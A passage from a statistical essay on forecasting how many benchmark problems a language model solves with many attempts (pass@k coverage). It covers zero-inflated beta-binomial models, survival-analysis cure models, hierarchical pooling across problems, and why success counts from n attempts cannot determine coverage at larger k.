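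The scorer can also make success impossible. Unit tests with a bug may reject every correct program. If the answer key is wrong, every correct answer fails, and the model can be marked correct only by making the same mistake.

Scorers make errors in the other direction too. Let r be the chance that an attempt is truly correct. If the scorer accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, the chance that it accepts an attempt is

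p = τr + f(1 − r).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses this formula to study imperfect checkers. If τ = 0 and f = 0, p is zero even for a model that always answers correctly. If r = 0 and f = 0.001, the model can never solve the problem, but the scorer will almost certainly accept at least one of 10,000 attempts.

Error rates of this size are realistic. Iyengar compared HumanEval's original tests with a more thorough set. Chen and colleagues used this benchmark for Codex. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

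Lucky guesses have a similar effect even when the scorer makes no mistakes. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and 10,000 guesses will almost certainly include the right number. The problem then counts towards coverage, because pass@k depends only on what the scorer accepts. Forecasting mathematical ability would require looking at the reasoning as well.

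### When the difference matters

For a forecast at a fixed k, a problem with p far below 1/k can be treated as unsolvable, because setting p to zero would hardly change the forecast.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a general bound. If a share π of the problems in a difficulty distribution has p = 0, raising their success probability to a small ε changes the results of n attempts at a randomly chosen problem with probability at most πnε. But it increases coverage by π as n grows without limit.

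Suppose 25 of the 100 problems have p = 0 in one case and p = 0.000001 in another. In the second case, a test with 100 attempts per problem has only a 0.25% chance of producing any success on those 25, so it almost never reveals the difference. At 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage differs between the two cases by only 0.0025, which a forecaster can ignore. The difference grows to 0.16 at a million attempts and approaches 0.25 as attempts continue to increase.

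The difference also affects what to do about an unsolved problem. If p is tiny but positive, more attempts will eventually solve it. If the length limit is too short or the tests are broken, more attempts waste money, but raising the limit or repairing the tests may make an impossible problem easy.

### Adding a lump at zero

The beta-binomial model assumes that the success probability p follows a beta distribution across a benchmark's problems. In the zero-inflated version, a share π of the problems is unsolvable (p = 0), and p follows Beta(α, b) across the rest. The parameter α is also the left-tail exponent for the solvable problems.

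A solvable problem has no successes in n attempts with probability

q = B(α, b + n) / B(α, b),

where B is the same integral as in the posterior predictive forecast for a single problem. All of the structural zeros have zero counts, and so does a fraction q of the solvable problems. The expected share of zero-success problems is therefore π + (1 − π)q. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given zero is structural is

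π / (π + (1 − π)q).

As n grows, q shrinks and this chance rises. With π = 0.25 and a Beta(1, 7.14) distribution for the solvable problems, a problem has a 44% chance of being impossible after ten failures in a row, 83% after 100, and 98% after 1,000. These percentages depend on the assumed π. If π = 0, the formula gives zero after any number of failures.

Expected coverage at k attempts is

(1 − π)(1 − B(α, b + k) / B(α, b)).

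The ratio of the two integrals goes to zero as k grows, so coverage levels off at 1 − π, where π is the share of impossible problems. The beta distribution does not affect this ceiling.

A coverage curve that is slowing down has not necessarily reached a ceiling, because each further attempt adds less coverage than the one before whether or not some problems have a success rate of zero. Knowing both the average success rate and the correlation between attempts at a randomly chosen problem isn't enough to identify a ceiling either. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* constructs two difficulty distributions that both have an average p of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1. One is Beta(0.9, 8.1), under which coverage approaches 100%. The other has only two values, 0 and 0.19, and coverage levels off at 10/19, or about 53%.

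### Two explanations for the same 30 zeros

Many combinations of π and q fit the running example, because the number of zeros determines only the sum π + (1 − π)q. If that sum is 0.30, π can be anything from 0 to 0.30.

Two models can both predict zero successes in 100 attempts on 30% of problems. In the no-lump model, every problem is solvable and p follows Beta(0.15, 0.24). The exponent of 0.15 puts p very close to zero for many problems. In the lump model, a quarter of the problems are impossible and p follows Beta(1, 7.14) on the rest, so few of the solvable problems are extremely hard. The table shows the expected residual failure under each model.

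| Attempts per problem | No lump (α = 0.15) | Lump (π = 0.25, α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The chance c that a zero-success problem is solved within 10,000 fresh attempts is 0.50 under the no-lump model and 0.16 under the lump model. Forecast coverage is 0.85 under the no-lump model and 0.75 under the lump model. By a million attempts, the forecast share of problems still unsolved is more than three times as high under the lump model.

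The no-lump model has no ceiling on coverage in theory, but coverage rises so slowly that reducing residual failure to 1% would take about 700 billion attempts per problem.

Making ten times as many attempts at each unsolved problem would only weakly distinguish the two models. With another 900 attempts at each of the 30 unsolved problems, the no-lump model predicts that about nine will be solved, and the lump model predicts four or five. These counts vary so much by chance that if researchers chose the no-lump model whenever at least seven problems were solved, they would be wrong about one time in six, whichever model was true. The extra attempts would total 27,000, nearly three times as many as in the whole original test.

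A forecaster could distinguish these particular models much sooner by using the 70 solved problems, because the average success probability is 0.39 without the lump and 0.09 with it. But most of that difference comes from the easy problems, and the forecaster can change the assumptions about those while keeping the lump. If π stays at 0.25 and the solvable problems follow Beta(0.44, 0.41), the model still predicts 30% zeros, and its average success probability is 0.39, the same as the no-lump model's. Its residual failure at 10,000 attempts is 0.26.

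Problems with very few successes provide little evidence for choosing between the two models here. The no-lump model predicts 4.5 problems with exactly one success in 100 attempts, and the lump model with Beta(1, 7.14) predicts 4.7, a difference too small to detect with a benchmark of 100 problems. A statistical fit estimates π by comparing the number of zeros with the number that a beta distribution predicts from the problems with one success, two successes and so on. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a beta distribution describes the solvable problems all the way down to zero.

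### Lumps in simulated and real benchmarks

Forecasts are too optimistic when some problems are impossible but the fitted distribution has no lump at zero. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark of 100 problems, half with p = 0.3 and half with p = 0. They used an ordinary beta-binomial model to forecast coverage at 1,000 attempts, where the true value is one half. When they spread the attempts evenly over the problems, the forecasts were too high and improved slowly as the budget grew. They explain that the model could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones that had not yet been solved.

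The error can be large. If each problem gets 100 attempts, the best-fitting beta distribution has an exponent of about 0.19, and the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 0.73. A beta distribution cannot assign positive probability to p = 0 exactly, so the fit spreads the impossible problems over small positive values of p. Some of these values are large enough to imply success within 1,000 attempts.

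Kazdan and colleagues got much better results with a dynamic rule that always picks the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. An easy problem in this simulation needs 3.3 attempts on average for its first success, so after about 170 attempts at the 50 easy problems, the remaining attempts all go to the impossible ones and the forecast quickly approaches one half.

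The proof that the dynamic method converges does not cover this case because it assumes that every p is strictly between 0 and 1. Every problem then eventually has another success, so the rule keeps returning to all of them. If even one problem is impossible, the rule never returns to the others once each has a success. The simulation is encouraging, but it has only two levels of difficulty and nothing between 0 and 0.3. On a real benchmark, the hard part is distinguishing impossible problems from those with p around 0.0001.

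In an appendix, Kazdan and colleagues also combined dynamic sampling with a model that assigns some probability to a success rate of exactly zero. They plotted its forecasts against those of other methods on competition programming and mathematics problems and on harmful requests. Their main method is the beta-binomial model without this added probability at zero.

Some evidence suggests that a lump at zero helps on certain benchmarks. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2026) fitted models of this family to the programming benchmarks CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. They found explicit zero inflation "particularly informative" in one setting, where much of the difficulty distribution lay at or near zero. Their other settings, which had low or high single-attempt success rates, illustrated different uses of the models.

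Benchmarks differ widely in this respect in Iyengar's data. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a success rate near zero on 44 of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. In a short test, most of these 44 would have looked impossible. Yet with 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage reached 98%, leaving only two or three problems unsolved. Some of the successes may have been lucky guesses, but a forecaster who had placed a large probability mass at a success rate of zero would have been badly wrong. On CodeContests, by contrast, none of three models solved most of the problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

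Iyengar also tested forecasts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from real projects, treating each of 175 AI systems as one attempt. Twenty-six of the issues were not resolved by any system. Iyengar used the results of 4 to 32 randomly chosen systems to forecast how many issues at least one system would resolve in larger groups of up to 167. Forecasts from a beta distribution were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points, because it gave too little weight to unsolvable issues. Forecasts from a more flexible distribution, which can put extra probability at a success rate of zero, were off by an average of 2.2 points.

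But a power law, which has no such lump, did slightly better, with an average error of 1.9 points, though its advantage over the flexible distribution could easily be due to chance. At the largest numbers of systems, the power law's forecasts averaged 0.5 to 3.6 points too high, depending on the size of the starting sample, as one would expect if some issues were close to unsolvable. These results are only indirect evidence about repeated sampling, because 175 different systems vary in ways that 175 attempts by one model do not. They also can't show that any of the 26 issues is impossible to solve.

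### How long a test has to run

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades. After a cancer treatment, some patients are cured and others will eventually relapse, but a study ends before all the relapses have happened. At that point, a cured patient looks the same as one who has yet to relapse.

The standard cure model goes back to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952, according to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026). If π is the cured share and S₀(t) is the chance that an uncured patient has not relapsed by time t, the share of all patients without a relapse by time t is

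π + (1 − π)S₀(t).

As t grows, S₀(t) falls to zero and the curve flattens at π. The same formula describes a benchmark if time is the number of attempts, a relapse is the first success, and the cured patients are the impossible problems.

In 1992, Maller and Zhou proposed estimating the cured share from the height at which the observed curve ends. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) states that, as a study includes more patients, this estimate approaches the true cured share only if every uncured patient would relapse within the longest possible follow-up. Statisticians call this condition sufficient follow-up.

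In the running example, the observed curve ends at 0.30, so this method would estimate that all 30 unsolved problems are impossible. The forecast for 10,000 attempts is then 0.70, the same as the pass@k formula gives with an observed rate of 0/100 for those problems. The method is sound when follow-up is sufficient, but 100 attempts do not ensure that it is.

Follow-up on a benchmark is never strictly sufficient, because even at p = 0.5 any number of attempts can fail in a row, though a long run of failures is extremely unlikely. In practice, q, the chance of a zero count on a solvable problem, only needs to be negligible. If the researchers knew that no solvable problem had p below 0.01, 1,000 attempts per problem would be plenty, because the chance that all of them fail on a solvable problem would be at most about 0.00004. The share of zeros would then be a good estimate of π. If solvable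 problems could have p as low as one in a million, the test would need several million attempts per problem.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) distinguishes sufficient follow-up from the purely mathematical condition that different parameter values must give different predictions. A cure model may satisfy the mathematical condition and still give unreliable estimates if follow-up is too short, so researchers have to check follow-up for each study. The zero-inflated beta-binomial model has the same weakness, because fitting it to a test of 100 attempts can give a value for π even if the coverage curve is far from flat.

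No check is fully reliable. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) suggests looking at the length of the flat part of the survival curve and at how many patients remain under observation there. In its simulations, a formal test that Maller and Zhou proposed in 1996 gave false alarms considerably more often than its nominal error rate, especially with longer follow-up. *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) recommends combining the flat part of the curve with expert medical knowledge. Doctors may know from earlier studies that a certain cancer rarely relapses after ten years. Nobody has comparable knowledge of after how many attempts a language model will no longer solve a new problem.

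In the running example, looking for a plateau would do little to tell the two models apart. Between the 50th and the 100th attempt, the no-lump model predicts that about three more problems will be solved, while the lump model with Beta(1, 7.14) predicts about four. The lump model's curve is steeper at this stage, even though it eventually levels off. Its plateau becomes clear only between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, where it predicts half an additional solved problem and the no-lump model predicts six. A test long enough to show this would already have measured coverage at 10,000 attempts, making a forecast unnecessary.

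## Pooling information across problems

A model's results on the benchmark problems it has solved give some idea of how common very small success probabilities are. If many problems have one, two or three successes, there are probably others with slightly smaller success probabilities that happened to have none. In hierarchical modelling, the forecaster uses this information by estimating one prior from the counts on all the problems, instead of choosing a prior for each.

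### Estimating the shared distribution

Statisticians often explain the method with baseball. A tutorial from Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, tries to predict how 18 players batted in the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at-bats. Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in his first 45, a rate of 0.40, but hit at 0.35 for the rest of the season. Max Alvis started at 0.16 and then hit at 0.20. Both moved towards the group's overall rate of about 0.27, as expected if luck had exaggerated their early results.

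Giving every player the same rate (complete pooling) ignores real differences in skill, while estimating each player separately (no pooling) treats luck as skill. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates how much the players really differ and moves each estimate towards the group accordingly. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it is strongest for players with few at-bats.

On a benchmark, the problems take the place of the players. Each problem has its own success probability p, drawn from a Beta(α, β) distribution that all the problems share. The number of successes s in n attempts then follows a binomial distribution with that p. Averaging over the possible values of p gives the probability of s successes:

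C(n, s) · B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β).

This is the beta-binomial likelihood that Kazdan and colleagues use. They multiply it over all the problems and choose the α and β that maximize the product. The number of attempts n can differ between problems.

For a zero-success problem, C(n, 0) is 1 and the contribution is B(α, β + n) / B(α, β). Bay and Yearick write it with gamma functions:

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + n) / Γ(α + β + n)].

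When n is large, this probability is close to n^(−α) · Γ(α + β) / Γ(β). A zero count is much like a reading below an instrument's detection limit, in that the true value is low but not known exactly. The fit therefore uses the probability of observing a zero count instead of assuming that the success rate is zero.

Once we have estimated α and β, we can forecast a zero-success problem the same way as a single problem with a beta prior. The posterior is Beta(α, β + n), and c is about 1 − (n/(n + k))^α, but α now comes from the benchmark. Every zero-success problem with the same n gets the same forecast, because the model uses no information about each problem except its counts.

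### A fit to the running example

Suppose the 70 solved problems in the running example have these invented counts: 10 problems with 2 successes in 100 attempts, 10 with 10 successes, 10 with 30, and 40 with 95. Together with the 30 zeros, these counts give a maximum-likelihood fit of about Beta(0.18, 0.33). The forecast for a zero-success problem is then c = 0.57 at 10,000 attempts.

Suppose the model solves each of the 40 easy problems 50 times in 100 instead of 95, and the other 60 counts stay the same. The model will still almost certainly solve the easy problems in the larger run, but the new fit is about Beta(0.31, 1.24).

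| | Easy problems at 95/100 | Easy problems at 50/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Fitted β | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Chance of success in 10,000 attempts for a zero (c) | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Forecast coverage | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Zero-success problems expected to stay unsolved | 13 | 7 |
| Attempts for an even chance on a zero | 4,500 | 800 |

The model has become worse at the easy problems, but its forecast success rate on the unsolved problems has risen, even though nothing about those problems justifies the increase.

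This happens because a beta distribution has only two parameters. Bay and Yearick derive its mean, α/(α + β), and the correlation between two attempts at a randomly chosen problem, 1/(α + β + 1). Fixing the mean and correlation also fixes α and β, so the tail near zero can't be adjusted separately.

When 40 problems have 95 successes each, the fitted distribution must concentrate probability near p = 1, which requires a β well below 1. If those problems have 50 successes each instead, that concentration disappears and β rises to 1.24. With α still at 0.18, the expected number of problems with zero successes would then be 42. The data contain only 30, so α must also rise, which makes very small success probabilities rarer and the forecast more optimistic.

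The result is a compromise that fits no part of the data exactly. The expected number of zeros is 28 under the first fit and 23 under the second. Comparing the expected and observed numbers of zeros is an easy way to check a fit, but the check is weak here because chance alone could produce a difference of seven among 100 problems.

A third parameter can make the fitted tail depend less on the easy problems. In their work explaining the power laws, Schaeffer and colleagues used a scaled beta distribution, whose upper limit on p can be less than 1. This would suit the second set of counts, where no problem has more than 50 successes. Kazdan and colleagues derived a likelihood for the scaled version and found that the extra parameter did not improve their predictions. It adds flexibility only at the top of the distribution, while α still has to describe both the moderately hard problems and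 the nearly impossible ones.

### One fitted distribution or many

Empirical Bayes means choosing the best α and β and then treating them as known. Full Bayes also puts a prior on α and β and averages the forecast over the pairs that remain plausible.

In the first fit, the standard error of α is about 0.03, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.13 to 0.24 for α and values of c from 0.46 to 0.68. Averaging over this uncertainty raises the forecast chance that a zero-success problem stays unsolved only from 0.433 to about 0.436. With 10 problems instead of 100, in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.09, and the uncertainty would matter much more.

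The main benefit of full Bayes is therefore a realistic interval around the forecast. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, argues that error bars for a whole benchmark's pass@k require a hierarchical Bayesian model, and that it is unclear how to construct a comparable interval with standard frequentist methods. But any such interval assumes the chosen family of distributions is right. In the running example, changing the easy problems moved α by 0.13, nearly five times its standard error.

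The priors on α and β also need care. Stan's baseball tutorial uses a uniform prior on the mean α/(α + β) and a prior on the sum α + β that falls off as a power of the sum and excludes values below 1. That is safe for baseball players, who are so alike that the sum should be far above 1. On benchmarks, success probabilities often cluster near both 0 and 1, which pushes the sum below 1. The baseball prior would rule out the first fit, which has a sum of 0.51. Forcing the sum above 1 on the same data raises α to about 0.33 and c from 0.57 to 0.78.

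There are also two ways to turn a fitted distribution into a forecast. Kazdan and colleagues average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted beta distribution. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* calculates a posterior for each problem from its own counts, and Verine and colleagues also use posterior predictive estimates. In the running example with easy problems at 50/100, averaging over the fitted beta gives a coverage of 0.95, and the separate posteriors give 0.93. Residual failure is about a quarter lower with the first method because the fitted distribution implies an expected 23 problems with zero successes, while the test had 30.

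The average over the fitted distribution applies to new problems from the same source. For the 100 problems already in the test, the separate posteriors are better because they depend on which problems the model failed.

### A different tail from the same middle

A normal distribution on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is a common alternative to the beta distribution. The Stan tutorial considers both and notes that their posteriors have rather different shapes. For long extrapolation, the important difference is in the left tail.

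The first fitted beta distribution, Beta(0.18, 0.33), puts half of the problems below p = 0.15 and 30% below p = 0.01. A normal distribution on the log-odds with mean −1.73 and standard deviation 5.5 matches both figures, but the two distributions differ at smaller p. The beta puts 13% of problems below 0.0001 and 5.6% below one in a million, compared with 9% and 1.4% for the normal.

With the normal distribution, c is 0.72 instead of 0.57. Of the 30 zero-success problems, eight or nine remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, compared with 13 under the beta. After a million attempts, 1.4 remain unsolved under the normal and 5.6 under the beta, a factor of four difference.

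With each tenfold decrease in success rate, the number of problems with lower rates shrinks by a constant factor under the beta distribution but by a growing factor under the normal, so residual failure under the normal eventually falls faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues observed power laws, which favour a beta-like tail within the range they measured. However, a normal distribution this wide can look close to a power law over a few factors of ten, so the observed curves do not show which tail continues below that range.

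### When every problem has zero successes

Pooling needs some successes to work with. Suppose that a model fails all 100 attempts at every one of 100 problems. The likelihood is then

[B(α, β + 100) / B(α, β)]^100.

This likelihood is always below 1 but approaches 1 as α goes to zero or β goes to infinity, so no pair of values maximizes it. In the limit, all the probability is at p = 0, and the forecast is that the model will never solve anything.

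The data barely distinguish this limit from much more optimistic alternatives. Beta(1, 100,000) and Beta(0.000193, 1) both give the observed failures a probability of about 0.90. But with 10,000 further attempts per problem, the expected number of problems solved out of 100 is about nine under the first and below 0.1 under the second. The forecaster can only choose between them by using a prior on α and β, and so is no better off than someone with a single zero count and no other information.

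Software may hide this by returning numbers anyway. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* fits its beta prior by searching over values of ln a and ln b between −12 and 12, which is reasonable for data with successes and failures. On the all-zero benchmark, the search would stop at the smallest allowed a and the largest allowed b, giving a chance of success in 10,000 attempts of about four in ten million. The limits of the search would determine that number, however precise it looks.

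A few successes prevent the collapse, but α is still poorly determined. This matters in practice for safety tests, where a well-defended model may almost never produce the harmful behaviour.

### Are the unsolved problems the same kind of problem?

Hierarchical models usually assume that the problems are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any counts, the forecaster has no reason to expect one problem to have a higher success probability than another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* calls independent draws from a common population "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee of benchmark construction", and adds that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

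Benchmark designers often deliberately mix different kinds of problems. The MATH benchmark, for example, covers seven subjects and labels each problem with a difficulty level from 1 to 5. If most of the solved problems are algebra and most of the unsolved ones are geometry, the solved problems may be a poor guide to the unsolved ones. The unsolved problems might all require a skill that the model lacks, and then even problems with one or two successes would be a misleading guide.

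One test is to divide the problems by a feature known beforehand, such as subject, and fit each group separately. Suppose the running example has 50 algebra problems with 5 zeros and 50 geometry problems with 25 zeros. For simplicity, β is fixed at 1 and α is chosen to match the share of zeros. Fitting all 100 problems together gives α = 0.24 and c = 0.67, so 20 of the 30 unsolved problems should be solved within 10,000 attempts. Fitting the groups separately gives α = 0.47 and c = 0.89 for algebra, and α = 0.14 and c = 0.47 for geometry, so only 16 of the 30 should be solved.

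Splitting the problems into groups changes both the forecast total and which problems the language model is expected to solve. The groups can't be too small, because small groups have few counts and a group with only zeros has no maximum-likelihood fit. Adding a level to the statistical model avoids this by drawing each group's distribution from a wider one, so that estimates for small groups also use data from the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, provides a framework of this kind for AI evaluations. For a group with only zeros, most of the forecast would then come from the other groups, which again requires assuming that they are comparable.

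Prompts can be grouped without labels. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They found signs of clustering in every benchmark they examined, including HumanEval. Their model gives all prompts in a group the same success probability, places a uniform prior on that probability, and estimates the number of groups from the data.

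In tests on four adversarial test sets, with two small models and 25 attempts per prompt, grouping prompts reduced the mean absolute error of the predictions by 4% to 73% compared with using one rate for all prompts or a separate rate for each. The study also found that treating the prompts as independent could overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If 100 benchmark problems amount to 25 independent ones, the standard error of α is about twice the value calculated by treating all 100 as independent.

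This is good evidence for using similarity between prompts, but not for extrapolating from zero successes to many more attempts. Llewellyn and colleagues chose test sets with success rates above zero. They also assume that all prompts in a group share one success rate, which is a strong assumption for a problem with no observed successes. If a prompt with no successes in 25 attempts is grouped with one that succeeded once in 25, the shared rate has a posterior mean of 2/52, or about 0.04. The model would then predict near-certain success within 10,000 attempts on both prompts, even if one of them is impossible. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting success probabilities vary within a group as a possible extension.

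*Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) builds a separate prior for each task. It retrieves similar tasks with existing results, turns each into a beta distribution, and uses their mixture as the new task's prior. Two unsolved problems can then get different forecasts if they resemble different earlier tasks. However, the component with the smallest first parameter dominates the mixture close to p = 0. A single retrieved task that the model almost never solved could therefore determine the forecast for very large k, and failures on the new task would increase that component's weight.

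Another option is to predict the success probability directly from features of the problem. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) does this with question embeddings for ten model configurations on MATH problems. Its model estimates the chance that one attempt finishes correctly within a given number of tokens. The paper then adjusts these estimates with a beta-binomial model, following Kazdan and colleagues, to allow for differences in difficulty that the embeddings do not explain.

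The adjustment brought average predictions closer to the measured pass@k, but the comparisons cover at most ten attempts per question. The results show that a question's text contains some information about its difficulty. It is much harder to determine whether the text can also distinguish a success probability of 0.001 from one of 0.00001, because the training data would need to include problems with such low rates and enough attempts to measure them.

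### How well pooled forecasts have performed

Kazdan and colleagues tested pooled forecasts against existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, taken from CodeContests, MATH and a set of harmful requests, with three to six models per dataset. Each forecast used a budget of 10 to 10,000 of these attempts for the whole benchmark to predict coverage at up to 10,000 attempts per problem. For 128 problems, the largest budget allows about 78 attempts each, close to the running example.

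Kazdan and colleagues compared several methods, including log-log regression, which fits a straight line to log coverage against the log of the number of attempts. They object that the points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The line also has no upper limit, although coverage cannot exceed 1. If coverage is 0.50 at 10 attempts and 0.70 at 100, the line through these points predicts 0.98 at 1,000 attempts and 1.37 at 10,000. In their experiments, the regression often predicted coverage above 1, and they had to cap those forecasts at 1 before calculating errors.

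They also tested a binned fit adapted from Schaeffer and colleagues. It estimates each problem's success probability as s/n, sorts the estimates into bins that are narrower near zero, and fits a beta distribution to the number of problems in each bin. Binning avoids evaluating the beta density at an estimate of exactly 0, where it has no usable value. But it puts every zero-success problem in the lowest bin, whatever the problem's true success probability.

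Kazdan and colleagues simulated 10,000 problems with success probabilities p spread evenly between 0 and 1 and made 100 attempts at each. About 99 of these should have no successes, although only about 10 have p below 0.001. If the lowest bin ended at 0.001, it would contain roughly ten times as many problems as it should. In this simulation, the binned fit gave too much weight to the left tail, which Kazdan and colleagues attribute to the bin widths. On the real datasets, the binned fit consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

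The beta-binomial fit avoids both problems by using the counts directly. Kazdan and colleagues combined it with their rule for making more attempts on hard problems, and report that the combination predicted measured coverage most accurately across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than a third of theirs.

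They give exact figures for one simulation with 64 problems, success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 256 attempts in total. The table shows the error in forecasting coverage at 1,000 attempts, converted from mean squared error to percentage points.

| Method | Equal attempts per problem | More attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Binned fit | 17 | 5 |

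The gap is large, but the simulation's setup gives the beta-binomial model an advantage. The simulated success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, Beta(1, 1), so the model has the right shape. The task is also easy, since true coverage at 1,000 attempts is about 99.9% and a forecaster who always predicted 100% would be off by only about 0.1 percentage points on average. The result shows that the binned fit can fail badly with four attempts per problem, but not that the beta-binomial fit can handle a difficult tail.

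Kazdan and colleagues report harder simulations in an appendix. They drew success probabilities from scaled beta and Kumaraswamy distributions, two similar families, in 32 settings with left-tail exponents of 0.15 and 0.4. These settings are more like real benchmarks, but both families have a power-law tail near zero. None of the settings has a tail like that of a normal distribution on the log-odds, which would test the assumption that matters most for zero counts.

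The comparison on real data is also limited because the main method combines a better likelihood with a different way of allocating attempts, while the other methods give each problem the same number. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of the allocation method is difficult to isolate on their datasets. In their simulations, the allocation method helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones, and made little difference when most problems were hard.

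Their convergence result also depends on the beta assumption. As the data accumulate, the method approaches the coverage implied by the best-fitting beta distribution. If the true difficulty distribution has another shape, that coverage can differ from the true coverage no matter how large the test is. Singh and Singh note that concentrating attempts on hard problems does not by itself remove this discrepancy. Good results on three kinds of benchmark suggest that the beta was a reasonable approximation for them. These results are weaker evidence for a new benchmark with a different mixture of easy and hard problems, as the effect of the 40 easy problems in the running example shows.

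Verine and colleagues (ICML 2026) use the fitted distribution partly to judge whether more sampling is worthwhile. They propose ΔPass, which uses the beta-binomial model to measure how much a benchmark result could still improve, and they warn that its interpretation depends on the fitted prior being a good approximation. In the running example, such a measure would suggest more room for improvement when the model solves the easy problems half the time than when it solves them 95% of the time, although the 30 unsolved problems are the same.

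## What success counts cannot settle

The beta-binomial model gives a single forecast because it assumes a shape for the difficulty distribution. Testing the language model on thousands of problems instead of a hundred generally does not remove the need for such an assumption. Singh and Singh show in a September 2026 preprint that if each problem gets n attempts, even an unlimited number of problems usually leaves coverage at k attempts undetermined when k is greater than n.

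The simplest case is n = 1. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of a million problems and solves half of them. Every problem might have p = 0.5, or half might have p = 0 and the other half p = 1. With two attempts per problem, the model would solve 75% of the problems under the first possibility but only 50% under the second. Testing another million problems once each would not distinguish the two possibilities, because the expected success rate is one half in both.

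A second attempt at each problem would show whether every p is 0.5 or every p is either 0 or 1, because about half the problems would have one success and one failure in the first case and none would in the second. But other pairs of distributions would still give the same results. For example, p might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 on one benchmark, while on another, half the problems have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. With three attempts per problem, both benchmarks would produce zero, one, two and three successes on about a quarter of the problems each. After 100 attempts, about 1% of problems would remain unsolved on the first benchmark, compared with about two in 100 billion on the second.

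### The first n moments

The general result concerns the moments of the difficulty distribution. The j-th moment, m_j, is the average of p^j over the problems, or the chance that j attempts at a randomly chosen problem all succeed. The expected share of problems with s successes in n attempts is

C(n, s) × the average of p^s (1 − p)^(n−s).

Multiplying this out leaves only powers of p up to n, so the first n moments determine the whole distribution of success counts. The distribution also determines these moments, because averaging C(s, j)/C(n, j) over the problems gives an unbiased estimate of m_j for any j up to n. The exact distribution of counts therefore contains the same information as the first n moments.

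Residual failure at k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands to

1 − k·m_1 + C(k, 2)·m_2 − … ± m_k.

When the number of attempts being forecast, k, is at most the number tested, n, the success counts determine every moment the forecast depends on. A forecast for 10,000 attempts from a test of 100 depends on 9,900 more moments, which the counts restrict but usually do not determine.

The link between counts and moments was known before Singh and Singh applied it to pass@k and calculated how much it matters on real benchmarks. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) used it in *Learning Populations of Parameters* to study how well anyone can recover a set of unknown probabilities from a few trials of each. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) cites a 1999 paper by Wood for the same limitation. According to *Binomial Mixture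 Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021), the usual remedy is to assume either a beta distribution or one with a limited number of distinct values.

Their theorem states that for every k above n, there are two difficulty distributions with identical count distributions but different residual failure at k. In one such pair, the first distribution spreads p evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1. The second adds to that density a small multiple of the Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1, rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. This polynomial averages to zero when multiplied by any polynomial of degree n or less, so adding it leaves all the expected counts unchanged. But (1 − p)^k has a higher degree than n, and its average does change.

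With n = 64, adding a wave of height 0.8 lowers the density near p = 0 from 1 to 0.2. Both distributions have a left-tail exponent of 1, but the one with the wave has about half the residual failure of the other at k = 10,000 attempts, and this fraction approaches one fifth as k grows.

The exponent itself can also differ. Singh and Singh start from a density of 2p, which has an exponent of 2, and add a much smaller wave that changes the exponent to 1. At n = 64, the largest wave their construction allows raises residual failure by a factor of about 1.8 at 10,000 attempts and more than 100 at a million. Anyone who estimates the exponent of the left tail from 64 attempts per problem therefore has to assume something about the tail's shape. This is consistent with the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues that a power law in failure implies a power-law left tail.

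Their most striking pair compares the evenly spread distribution with one that has only 33 values of p, chosen so that both give exactly the same counts for n = 64. The smallest of these values is about 0.0013, so residual failure eventually falls exponentially, while on the evenly spread benchmark it falls as 1/(k + 1). The two residual failures differ by less than 10% at 1,000 attempts, but by 10,000 attempts the evenly spread benchmark's is more than 10,000 times the other.

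### Exceptions

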